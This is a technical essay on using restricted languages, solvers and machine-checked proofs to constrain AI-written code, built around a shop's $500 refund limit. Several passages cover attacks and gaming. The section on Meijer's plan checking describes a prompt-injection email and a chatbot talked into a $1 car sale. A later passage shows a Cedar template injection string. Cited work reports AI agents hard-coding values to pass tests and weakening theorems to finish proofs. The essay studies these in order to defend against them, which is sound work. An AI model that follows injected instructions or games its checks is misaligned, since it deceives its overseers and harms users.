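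As in LOOP, programs that halt can still take far too long, so Starlark in Go lets the application limit the number of steps. Drone, a tool that builds and tests software automatically, sets this limit at 50,000 by default. A step limit stops the same program at the same point on every computer, unlike an SMT solver's time limit. But a single step can repeat a piece of text a huge number of times, and the interpreter cannot limit a program's total memory. The Starlark in Go documentation recommends running untrusted code in a separate process, with the operating system enforcing limits on memory and time.

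A shop would take the same precaution with Python, so Starlark's loop restrictions give it little extra protection against a hostile author. Bazel benefits from two other restrictions. Once it has loaded a file, no other file can change that file's values, and dictionaries always list their contents in the same order. Bazel can therefore process many files in parallel without one interfering with another. Neither restriction depends on whether the language is Turing-complete, which supports matklad's argument.

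### Cedar

Cedar has no loops at all, not even bounded ones. A policy is a condition on a single request:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

permit (principal in Team::"supervisors",
        action == Action::"refund", resource);
```

Here `principal` is whoever makes the request, and `context` holds details that the application supplies. Cedar denies every request that no `permit` covers, and a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`.

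To test the spending limit, the analysis translates the policies into a formula, and an SMT solver searches for a permitted refund above $500. With the first policy alone, there is no such refund, because the amount would have to be both at most 500 and more than 500. With both policies, the solver finds one, such as a supervisor's request for $501. The shop can then decide whether it meant to allow such refunds.

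The same method compares two versions of a policy by searching for a request that the new version allows and the old one denies. This question is decidable for Cedar, but no algorithm can answer it for all Datalog programs. Cedar has no loops, so each policy is a finite formula, and its whole numbers have only 64 bits. Groups are harder to handle because they can be nested, as when a team belongs to a department within a larger division. Stating in general that membership carries upwards requires a "for every", so Cedar's translation states it only for the finitely many people and groups that the policies can examine. The developers have proved in Lean that the translation is sound and complete, so every counterexample is real, and the solver misses none if it is correct and finishes.

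Cedar's designers reported in 2024 that the analysis took less than a tenth of a second on average for their test policies. Policies written to be difficult may take longer. Cedar has "if" expressions and addition, so an AI could write the earlier sum with 100 conditions as a Cedar policy, and the solver might not finish analyzing it.

Overflow can also stop a policy from applying, because Cedar ignores any policy whose condition it cannot evaluate. Suppose a `forbid` blocks refunds when price times quantity exceeds 500. If the product is too large for 64 bits, Cedar ignores the `forbid`, and a broad `permit` could let the refund through. A person reading the policy could easily miss this, but the analysis takes such errors into account.

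Cedar has no loops, so a policy cannot add up the prices on an order. The application has to calculate the total and supply it in the context. AWS's service for AI agents similarly passes the details of each proposed tool call to a Cedar policy.

### eBPF

Cedar policies only return yes or no, whereas eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake there could crash the machine or expose its memory, so Linux checks every program with a *verifier* before loading it. The verifier follows each path through the program and tracks the range of values each register may hold. It rejects the program if any path might use memory it shouldn't or might never end.

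Linux allowed no loops in eBPF until 2019. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can follow every iteration to the end, but it rejects a program if checking it means processing more than a million instructions across all paths. A loop of 100 instructions that repeats 20,000 times needs two million, so the verifier rejects it, although the program would finish in a fraction of a second. Branches count toward the same limit, and each condition can double the number of paths. The verifier can stop following a path when it reaches a state covered by an earlier check, but this doesn't always prevent the doubling.

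The verifier also rejects some short programs that are safe. Suppose a and b are each between 0 and 1,000. A program adds them, checks that the sum is at most 10, and reads item a from a table numbered 0 to 10. This is safe because a cannot exceed the sum. But the verifier tracks each register's range separately, so its range for a still extends to 1,000. The programmer has to add a check that a is at most 10. A compiler may recognize that this check is redundant and remove it, and the verifier will then reject the program again.

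In 2022 Linux added the function `bpf_loop`, which repeats a block up to about 8.4 million times without requiring the verifier to follow every pass. These loops can be nested. Three nested loops could make about 6 × 10²⁰ passes, which would take nearly 19,000 years at a billion passes per second.

The verifier has had errors. In 2020 Manfred Paul used a mistake in how it calculated value ranges to take full control of a Linux machine at a hacking contest. Many Linux systems no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs, so they do not rely on the verifier alone to stop a hostile author. The verifier also does not check whether a program serves its intended purpose, so it would accept an AI-written filter that blocks a shop's own customers.

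### Clarity

Running a program on a blockchain costs a fee, called gas, for each step, and the network cancels any call that exceeds its gas limit. Stacks describes how this limit trapped money in GovernMental, a game on the Ethereum blockchain. The game's contract had to delete a table of players before it could pay out. The table grew so large that deleting it would have exceeded the limit, so the contract could not pay out.

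Clarity limits recursion and list length, which lets a tool calculate in advance the most resources a call could use. Its key-value tables need no maximum length, but a program cannot loop over them. A shop that keeps its buyers in such a table therefore cannot refund everyone who bought a faulty product in a single call. Each buyer has to claim a refund separately, or the shop has to submit the buyers in lists of, say, 200. Stacks considers looping over an unlimited table bad design anyway, which seems right for this kind of program.

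The documentation also says that Clarity reduces the problem of having too many paths to verify, because it has no unbounded loops. This removes one source of the problem, but a program without loops can still have too many paths, as the refund rule with 100 conditions does with 2¹⁰⁰. Every value in Clarity has a maximum size, so any question about the result of a single call is decidable in principle, but one 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to check one by one.

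### Plans written by AI agents

A Cedar policy applies to an agent's tool calls one at a time. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposes checking an agent's whole plan before the agent does anything. He describes a user who asks an agent to summarize her emails, one of which contains instructions to send the summary to an outsider without telling her. An ordinary agent reads the emails before choosing its next step, so it may obey. In Meijer's design, the agent first writes a complete plan to fetch the emails, summarize them and return the summary. The plan refers to the emails only by a variable name. When a program later opens the malicious email, the plan already exists and has no step that sends anything.

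Malicious instructions can also arrive earlier, for instance in a tool's description. A checker therefore tests the plan against rules, such as a ban on any flow of information from the inbox to an outside address. If the plan breaks a rule, none of its steps runs.

Meijer uses one restricted language for both plans and rules. An early form appears in *Virtual Machinations* (2024), and a talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), presents the current version, Universalis. Universalis consists of *Horn clauses*, which have the same form as Datalog rules, with English text around them. The talk's main example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. In Meijer's system, the dealer's rules state a minimum price for each model. An SMT solver searches for a customer, model and price that the plan accepts but the rules forbid. It finds the $1 sale, so the checker rejects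 the plan and the agent has to write another.

The best argument for this design is that wrongly rejecting an AI's plan does little harm. A human programmer whose correct program fails a check may lose a day, but an agent can try again in seconds. Meijer therefore recommends treating every plan as unsafe until it is proven safe. With a sound checker, the shop does not have to trust the agent. The checker is useful even if it rejects many good plans, provided that the agent eventually finds one that passes.

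Meijer rejects Lean for this purpose as too complicated. He also rejects Python as impossible to reason about, because importing a file runs code that can change what other code does. The general point holds, since an import can replace almost any function that a refund rule calls. But the talk's example, an import that changes the result of 2 + 3, is exaggerated, because ordinary Python code cannot redefine integer addition.

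The design also depends on having the right rules. In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent's plan deletes every text file. The plan satisfies a rule that both files must be gone afterwards. To exclude it, the rule must also require that all other files remain. Letting the agent retry until a plan passes makes such omissions more dangerous, because each retry is another chance to find a gap in the rules.

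Meijer describes the check as testing whether one table is contained in another, and says the proofs are automatic. For recursive Horn clauses, that test is the containment problem for Datalog, which is undecidable. The solver is guaranteed to reach an answer only if the plans and rules avoid recursion and use a decidable kind of arithmetic.

Fixed plans also work badly for some tasks. If the user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the agent cannot list the steps before reading the email. Meijer acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's performance, although there were signs that writing code helps models reason. The tool that summarizes the emails is a language model, so a malicious email could still distort the summary. Meijer relies on conventional filters to address this, and on run-time checks for conditions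 that a checker cannot settle in advance. In a later talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026), the agent must submit a machine-checkable proof of safety with its plan.

### When users outgrow a language

People who find a restricted language too weak often keep it and generate its files with a stronger one. An essay in Increment gives the example of a server with one memory limit for its container and a smaller one for the Java program inside. A plain data format such as JSON cannot calculate the second limit from the first, so engineers commonly write a Python script to produce the file. The essay adds that many engineers have horror stories about generated configuration so complicated that finding the reason for a single setting took major effort.

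People also work around languages that do allow some calculation. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, has its own configuration language, HCL. A tool with a copy hosted on dotya.ml lets people write Starlark instead, because its author found HCL's loops and functions too limited. The forum post about Dhall goes further and recommends that tools accept only JSON and let users generate it however they like, so that even a terrible choice of language "doesn't become anyone else's problem."

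That argument works if a checker examines the generated file. A Python script may hang or contain mistakes, but the JSON it produces is finite, and the shop can compare every refund limit in it with 500. An AI that writes a Cedar policy is also an unrestricted generator, and Cedar's analysis of the policy is valid no matter who or what wrote it. If the shop generates files repeatedly, it has to check each one, because a check covers only the file it examined. People who review only the script don't see the generated files they are approving.

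Templates are riskier if they insert text after the check. Suppose a shop checks a policy that contains the condition `principal.name == "NAME"` and later replaces NAME with whatever a customer typed. If the customer types `x" || "a" == "a`, the condition becomes

```
principal.name == "x" || "a" == "a"
```

which is true for everyone. Cedar's own templates avoid this by inserting people and resources as values instead of as text.

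The application that calls the policy can also do some of the computation. To limit a customer's refunds to $2,000 a month, the shop could have a Python program add up the month's refunds and pass the result to Cedar as `context.total`. Cedar's analysis can then prove that the policy denies any refund that would take `context.total` above 2,000. It can't prove that `context.total` includes every refund, because it doesn't examine the Python program.

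## Keeping a general language and asking for a proof

Cedar's analysis cannot cover the Python program that adds up a customer's refunds, but someone could still prove that the program counts every refund. The shop could even drop restricted languages and let the AI write in any language, provided that each program came with a proof that it respects the $500 limit.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), designed this arrangement for computers that run code from strangers. An artificial refund rule shows how it works. The rule pays a dollar for each step of the Collatz calculation, starting from the order number, up to $500:

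```
def refund(order):
    n = order.number
    pay = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        pay = min(pay + 1, 500)
    return pay
```

Order 27 earns $111. Nobody knows whether the loop ends for every positive order number, but the spending limit is easy to prove:

1. The shop publishes a *safety policy*. It contains the requirement (if the rule finishes, it pays at most 500) and the rules of logic that a proof may use.
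2. The AI writes the rule and gives each loop an *invariant*, a statement that is true before every pass and when the loop ends. Here the invariant is pay ≤ 500.
3. A program called a *verification condition generator* turns the code into a formula whose truth guarantees the requirement. The formula has three parts. The invariant holds at the start, because 0 ≤ 500. Each pass preserves it, because if pay ≤ 500 then min(pay + 1, 500) ≤ 500. And if it holds when the loop ends, the payment is at most 500.
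4. The AI proves the formula and sends the proof with the rule.
5. The shop generates the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against it. It can then run the rule as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The shop doesn't have to trust the AI or the invariant. If the AI had chosen the invariant pay ≤ 600, the third part of the formula would be false and so have no proof. If someone tampers with the rule or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the rule that arrives is still safe. The shop does have to trust its own policy, the generator and the proof checker, though a basic version of Necula's checker took only a couple of pages of code.

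### Why Rice's theorem allows this

A proof is a finite text, and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so checking always ends. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the checker, because two programs can compute the same function and get different verdicts if only one of them came with a valid proof. The hard part is finding a proof, which the AI may fail to do.

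For some safe rules, the search is certain to fail. Let M be a program that searches for a proof of False in the shop's chosen logic and halts if it finds one, and take the earlier rule that pays 501 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. If the logic is consistent, M never halts and the rule is safe. But proving the rule safe within the logic would also prove the logic consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If the shop switched to a stronger logic, the same construction would produce another safe rule that could not be proved safe in that logic.

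Other safe rules have proofs that nobody finds. No algorithm can calculate from a rule's text how long its shortest proof might be, so an AI that has searched for a week cannot tell whether to continue. It can instead change the rule by adding a run-time check, such as a cap of 500, which Necula suggests doing wherever a proof is difficult.

Necula thought finding invariants was the main difficulty and doubted that the method would work for programs of realistic size. He expected better results from compilers that prove simple properties, such as correct use of types, while translating a program. For almost thirty years most software went unverified because proofs took so much work to write, but language models can now write them.

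### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for *fuzzing*, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each fuzz test has a *harness*, a small program that passes the input to some of the library's functions. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the harness served as the specification for the proofs, so nobody wrote a separate one.

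In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property to be proved is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts a single proof at about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. People don't need to read these lines, since Rocq checks them.

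The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes. OpenNET's examples include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantee doesn't cover programs with several threads, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. It covers only the calls that the harness makes, so it doesn't extend to applications that use the library differently. Users also have to trust the formal models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux processes, as well as Rocq, whose checker has had errors. *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses are suitable specifications. The property is also weak, because a library that returns wrong answers without crashing satisfies it, as would a refund program that paid every customer $600.

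RISC-V is much less common than x86, the processor design in most servers. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process.

### De Moura's argument and lean-zip

Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues for proofs in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) because an AI can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without solving the underlying problem. His example is a C compiler that AI agents wrote, which he says contains values hard-coded to pass its tests. A proof covers every input, so he concludes that an AI cannot game it. He wants a small open-source kernel from someone other than the AI's vendor to check the proofs, because the vendor would have a conflict of interest.

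De Moura also prefers step-by-step proofs to SMT solvers. After each step, Lean shows the AI what remains to be proved, whereas a solver that just fails gives it little information about what to try next.

De Moura's main example is lean-zip. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert the compression library zlib into Lean with minimal guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level and for all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). The size limit is a by-product of the fuel Claude used in the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

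The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form. Only the tests rule this out, so lean-zip depends on them as well as on the proof.

De Moura suggests writing fuller specifications as slow programs that are obviously correct. The shop and the AI could write a plain refund rule together. The AI would then write a faster version and prove that the two always pay the same amount. No algorithm can decide for every pair of rules whether they always pay the same amount, but an AI that derived one rule from the other has a good chance of proving that they do.

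### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even if an AI can't game a proof, it can game the statement that the proof establishes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) examines this problem in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer uses an `ensures` clause, such as `ensures pay <= 500`, to state what a piece of code must achieve. Without one, the verifier still checks that the code terminates and avoids certain errors, but it doesn't check that the result is right.

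Claude Opus 4.7 attempted short programming problems with an existing method, in which the model writes Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. The last two columns of the table give shares of the accepted programs.

| Benchmark | Accepted by the verifier | Has any `ensures` clause | Has one that uses the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
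| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The result is less bad than the title suggests. The researchers copied the prompt from the original method, and its example had no `ensures` clause, only tests to run later. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well the model writes specifications when asked to. The last column is also a crude measure. It leaves out a good clause, `ensures pay <= 500`, because that clause doesn't refer to anything in the separate specification file, but it counts a clause that refers to a condition that is always true. The experiment does establish that an acceptance rate of 99% can be almost unrelated to whether the programs are correct.

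The second experiment is more worrying, because it used the researchers' own system, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Vempaty and colleagues caution that errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some of these failures. They then examined 1,316 programs from the second set that had a valid proof and passed every test. Only 535 passed a further group of checks, one of which runs the specification to see whether it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones.

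A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it holds for a reason unrelated to the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The models were given a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). One model's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug.

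Software can catch some of these cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added the check after a theorem about the zeros of certain integrals turned out to have contradictory assumptions, although an earlier review had judged it faithful to the original. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that makers of model checkers, which test designs against formal requirements, have long used similar checks.

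People still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a verification of xv6, a small operating system, in which AI agents helped produce about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The researchers used a Rocq command to list the definitions their main theorems rely on, because an error in any of them could make a valid proof worthless.

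Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved. Readers could once assume that a famous verified system had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on it and others had reviewed it. AI now produces proofs far faster than reviewers can examine what those proofs establish. Keles also notes that anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program, whereas a claim about all inputs fails if a single definition is wrong.

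Experts get specifications wrong too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the company Cryspen wrote a formal specification of the encryption standard ML-KEM that computes a different function from the standard itself. On this account, the mismatch went unnoticed because the developers had set the proof tool to assume, without checking, that the code matched the specification.

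### Whether the model matches the code

A proof may also apply only to a simplified model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original paper on the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the real program.

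Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically, since correcting one translation rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. Another way to catch translation errors is to run the original and the translation on the same inputs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite parts of the standard Python interpreter in Lean, and tested each Lean version against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The work led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concerned errors that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

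Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of compiled code, so they did not have to model the programming language or trust the compiler. Keles welcomes this but thinks it addresses only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux can still be wrong.

### The refund rule under both approaches

| | Cedar policy, checked by a solver | General-purpose program with a proof |
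|---|---|---|
| What the AI must write | the policy | the program, its invariants and a proof |
| What the shop must trust | Cedar's implementation and the solver | the model of the language and the proof checker |
| What a failed attempt produces | usually a refund that breaks the limit, sometimes a timeout | no proof, and often no sign of whether the rule is unsafe |
| What the shop cannot use | rules that Cedar cannot express, such as one that adds up prices | safe rules for which the AI finds no proof |

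When a proof attempt fails, the shop should reject the rule and let the AI try again. The shop should also write the requirement itself and accept only the program, the invariants and the proof from the AI. Otherwise the AI could prove a weaker requirement than the shop intended, such as that refunds never exceed $5,000.

Both approaches need a correct statement of the spending limit. AWS's slip between "$500 or less" and "less than 500" could just as easily occur in a theorem. The shop's requirement fits on one line that anyone can read, but a full specification of zlib is much longer, and nobody has a formal definition of a fair refund. Restricting the language avoids the problem only for properties that the language guarantees for every program, such as halting in LOOP.

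### Using both

Restricted code is easier to prove things about. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes one of the first uses of proof-carrying code, for packet filters, which are small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. The usual method was BPF, the ancestor of eBPF, which banned loops and checked each use of memory while the filter ran. Necula and Lee's filters were machine code that could only jump forwards. Because the filters had no loops, their proofs needed no loop invariants, and the proofs made the memory checks unnecessary. These filters ran ten times faster than BPF filters.

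Total functional languages have a similar advantage, because proofs about their programs can use ordinary induction. Even within one language, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out, correct code can be very hard to prove anything about if its author ignored how the prover works. For example, a prover may easily handle a function that works through a list from one end but have trouble with one that starts from the other.

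A restricted language can also make a single proof cover many programs. The Lean proof that Cedar's translation into formulas is correct applies to every Cedar policy an AI writes. In a general-purpose language, each new rule needs its own proof. The shop could therefore keep its spending limits in Cedar, where the AI can revise them every day and the solver can check each revision. It would need a separate proof only for the Python program that supplies `context.total`, and that program should rarely change.

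## How well AI models write in restricted languages

The shop's plan relies on the AI to write good Cedar policies and, for the Python program, a proof. But models can write badly in a language that is expressive enough for the task. Their training data may contain little of it, or its checker may require more than a correct program. The shop then misses out on useful rules that the language can express.

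### The same tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs meet the specifications, a task they call *vericoding*. In Dafny and Verus, an SMT solver does most of the proving and the model adds loop invariants and hints, while in Lean the model has to write the proof itself. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers used language models to translate tasks between the languages, so many problems appear in all three.

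| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| All tasks, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| VerifiedCogen (172 tasks), at least one model | 96% | 78% | 44% |
| NumpyTriple (about 600 tasks), at least one model | 78% | 56% | 8% |
| BigNum (62 tasks), at least one model | 48% | 5% | 13% |

Some of the difficulty with Verus comes from the language itself. Its specifications use integers of unlimited size, but its programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model has to convert between them and prove that nothing overflows. Verus is also newer than Dafny, and models have been trained on fewer examples of it. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the difficulty with Lean mainly to training that concentrated on mathematics rather than code. They add that a person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step,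 whereas the models got such feedback only five times per task.

The NumpyTriple row is the best evidence here of how unfamiliar tools affect the models. The Lean versions of these tasks use `mvcgen`, a verification condition generator that was new at the time. The models solved very few of the tasks in Lean, but the problems were not especially hard, since they solved most of them in Dafny.

Imperfect translation could also explain part of the gap. In an inspected sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. *AlgoVeri* (2026) reduces this problem by using matching specifications in all three languages, but Dafny was still the easiest for models. The paper attributes the difficulty of Verus to its syntax and that of Lean to the number of possible proof steps.

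### More attempts and better tools

The low scores in Lean later improved. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, first with the original method and then with an agent. The agent could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
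|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, five attempts | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent, 10 calls to the model | 60.3% | 36.6% | 14.2% |
| Agent, 50 calls to the model | 95.0% | 57.0% | 24.6% |

With the original method, GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than GPT-5, which had scored 22.5% on the same tasks in 2025. This comparison may understate the newer model's improvement, because Yao ran it without reasoning and the 2025 paper does not state its reasoning setting. Even so, most of the gain clearly came from the agent's tools and larger budget. Yao changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

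On the BigNum tasks, which involve arithmetic on long binary numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of 62 after 10 calls, 20 after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests that the model may have been stuck on its first strategy. A team that stopped after 10 calls would have wrongly concluded that these tasks were too hard for the model. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 11 of them even after 50 calls, so more calls did not make up for the weaker model. *AlgoVeri* likewise reports that the strongest models keep improving as they repair failed proofs, while open models soon stop improving and gain more from starting again.

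The best score also rose on an older Dafny test in which the model only has to supply the missing proof hints, from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, but Claude's proofs about existing libraries show that models can also handle much larger programs.

### Languages with few examples

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) cites a test of difficult programming tasks in which 40% to 60% of the OCaml and Haskell programs failed to compile. For Rust, the failure rates of three leading models ranged from 18% to 39%. Rust's compiler is also strict, so a plausible explanation for the difference is that the models had less OCaml and Haskell code to train on. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can often use the compiler's messages to correct such errors. In the earlier tests of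 Datalog, for example, agents eliminated nearly all compile failures, but many programs that ran still gave wrong answers.

Wrong answers are also the harder problem in Ansible, a language for setting up servers. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to each write ten Ansible programs for each of 21 tasks, such as creating a directory. Only 334 of the 1,260 programs (26.5%) were correct. GPT-4 got 51% right, and the other five, all much smaller open models, averaged 22%.

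Just 42 programs had faulty syntax, but 596 failed when run. Many errors concerned facts about the servers rather than the language. To install the Python package numpy for a whole Debian system, a program must use the installer `apt` and the name `python3-numpy`, but many programs used a different installer or the wrong name. All 60 attempts to copy a file within a remote machine failed. Many of them copied the file from the machine running Ansible instead, which is what Ansible's copy command does by default. The study did not test the same tasks in another language, so it can't show how much of the failure rate is due to Ansible.

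Councilman and colleagues also built a checker, Astrogator. A person states the goal in a formal language that resembles English, with phrases such as "install numpy". Astrogator looks up details such as package names in a database the researchers compiled by hand. It then works out what the program would do to a server and compares this with the goal.

Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones, and about 80% of the programs it accepted were correct. It is not sound, since it accepted 70 incorrect programs. Of these, 49 were attempts at the file-copying task that would have worked if the machine running Ansible had held a file with the same contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions, so a careful user could spot the problem. It rejected correct programs mostly because the database allowed only one answer where several were valid, such as a web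 address with or without `.git` at the end. The researchers wrote the formal goals themselves, so these figures don't show how well the method would work when ordinary users write the goals.

### Blocking invalid code during writing

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are often a few characters long. *Constrained decoding* checks each proposed token and blocks it if no continuation could turn the text with that token added into a valid program. The model then has to use another token. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only finished programs.

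The simplest way to restrict a model's output is to enforce a grammar. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested this on TOML, a format for configuration files. With a complete grammar, a model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size) matched the reference file 48.1% of the time, up from 31.3% without it. A 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 40.3% to 41.3%. An 80-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% either way, because it already made almost no syntax errors.

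Grammar constraints also don't prevent most compile errors in languages with types. Mündler and colleagues found that only about 6% of compile errors in generated TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, were syntactic, so their tool also enforces types. For example, `parseInt` requires text. If a model has written `parseInt(num` and `num` is a number, the tool blocks a closing bracket but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

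Across six models, this more than halved the number of programs that failed to compile. The share of correct programs rose by an average of 3.5% when the models wrote code from scratch (for one model, from 79.6% to 81.8%) and by 37% when they repaired code that didn't compile. The median time per program rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on another.

The tool covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only when a model's unconstrained program had failed to compile. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program, and correctness usually fell. The best model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, dropped from 82.3% to 72.3%. The tool rejects some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it. On one task, a model tried to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later in the program. The tool blocked the name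 after `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an unrelated built-in function, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

An incomplete tool in effect creates a new restricted language. Even a restriction that looks harmless can badly disrupt a model. Biagiola and colleagues changed the TOML grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign. The new grammar could still express every configuration, but the 80-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and about 97% of its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Forbidding comments had no effect. Further training can help a model adapt. After training on the TypeScript tool's restrictions, the best model's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score.

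For a strong model, it may therefore be better to let it finish the program and then give it the compiler's errors. This also works with commercial models whose providers don't let customers control individual tokens.

### Checking safety at every token

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to enforce safety properties that types don't cover. The system is meant to block C code that could divide by zero, use a variable before it has a value, or follow a null pointer (one that points to no data). For example, it should allow `16 / num` only where earlier code has ruled out zero for `num`. For each proposed token, the solver has to determine whether the program can still be completed safely.

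The researchers tested the system with CodeLlama-13B, an older model, on 77 tasks. Between 22% and 25% of the solver's checks reached the five-second limit. Checks that approved a token took a median of one to two seconds, so checking every token of a 300-token function could take several minutes. Rejections typically took a few milliseconds. The slow checks often involved unfinished expressions. After `arr[i`, for example, the solver has to consider every expression that could begin with `i`. Checking only at the end of each statement would avoid much of this work.

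When a check times out, the system can reject the token, which is sound but may block good code, or accept it, in which case a later check may cover it. The experiment accepted such tokens, so the output was guaranteed safe only as far as the last successful check. The system also could not replace a token that later proved to be a mistake. If the model began an expression with `*`, which dereferences a pointer, it almost always got stuck, because it then needed a pointer already known to be safe. Maghera and colleagues did not measure how many finished programs solved their tasks, so the effect on correctness is unknown.

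### Valid programs that do the wrong thing

Like the checks in Dogwood's compiler, these constraints don't confirm that a program does what its author intended. If an AI writes `context.amount >= 500` in a Cedar policy instead of `context.amount <= 500`, the policy still has valid syntax and types, but it permits large refunds instead of small ones.

Catching such errors takes a specification, and models still do badly when they have to write it themselves. Vempaty and colleagues report results for 687 Rust problems, where an answer counts only if the program, its proof and its specification all pass. Their system succeeded on 7.8% of attempts, and the best previously published result was GPT-5.5's 5.5%. GPT-5.4 reached 95% in Lean when it was given the specifications, but the problems and languages differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to writing specifications.
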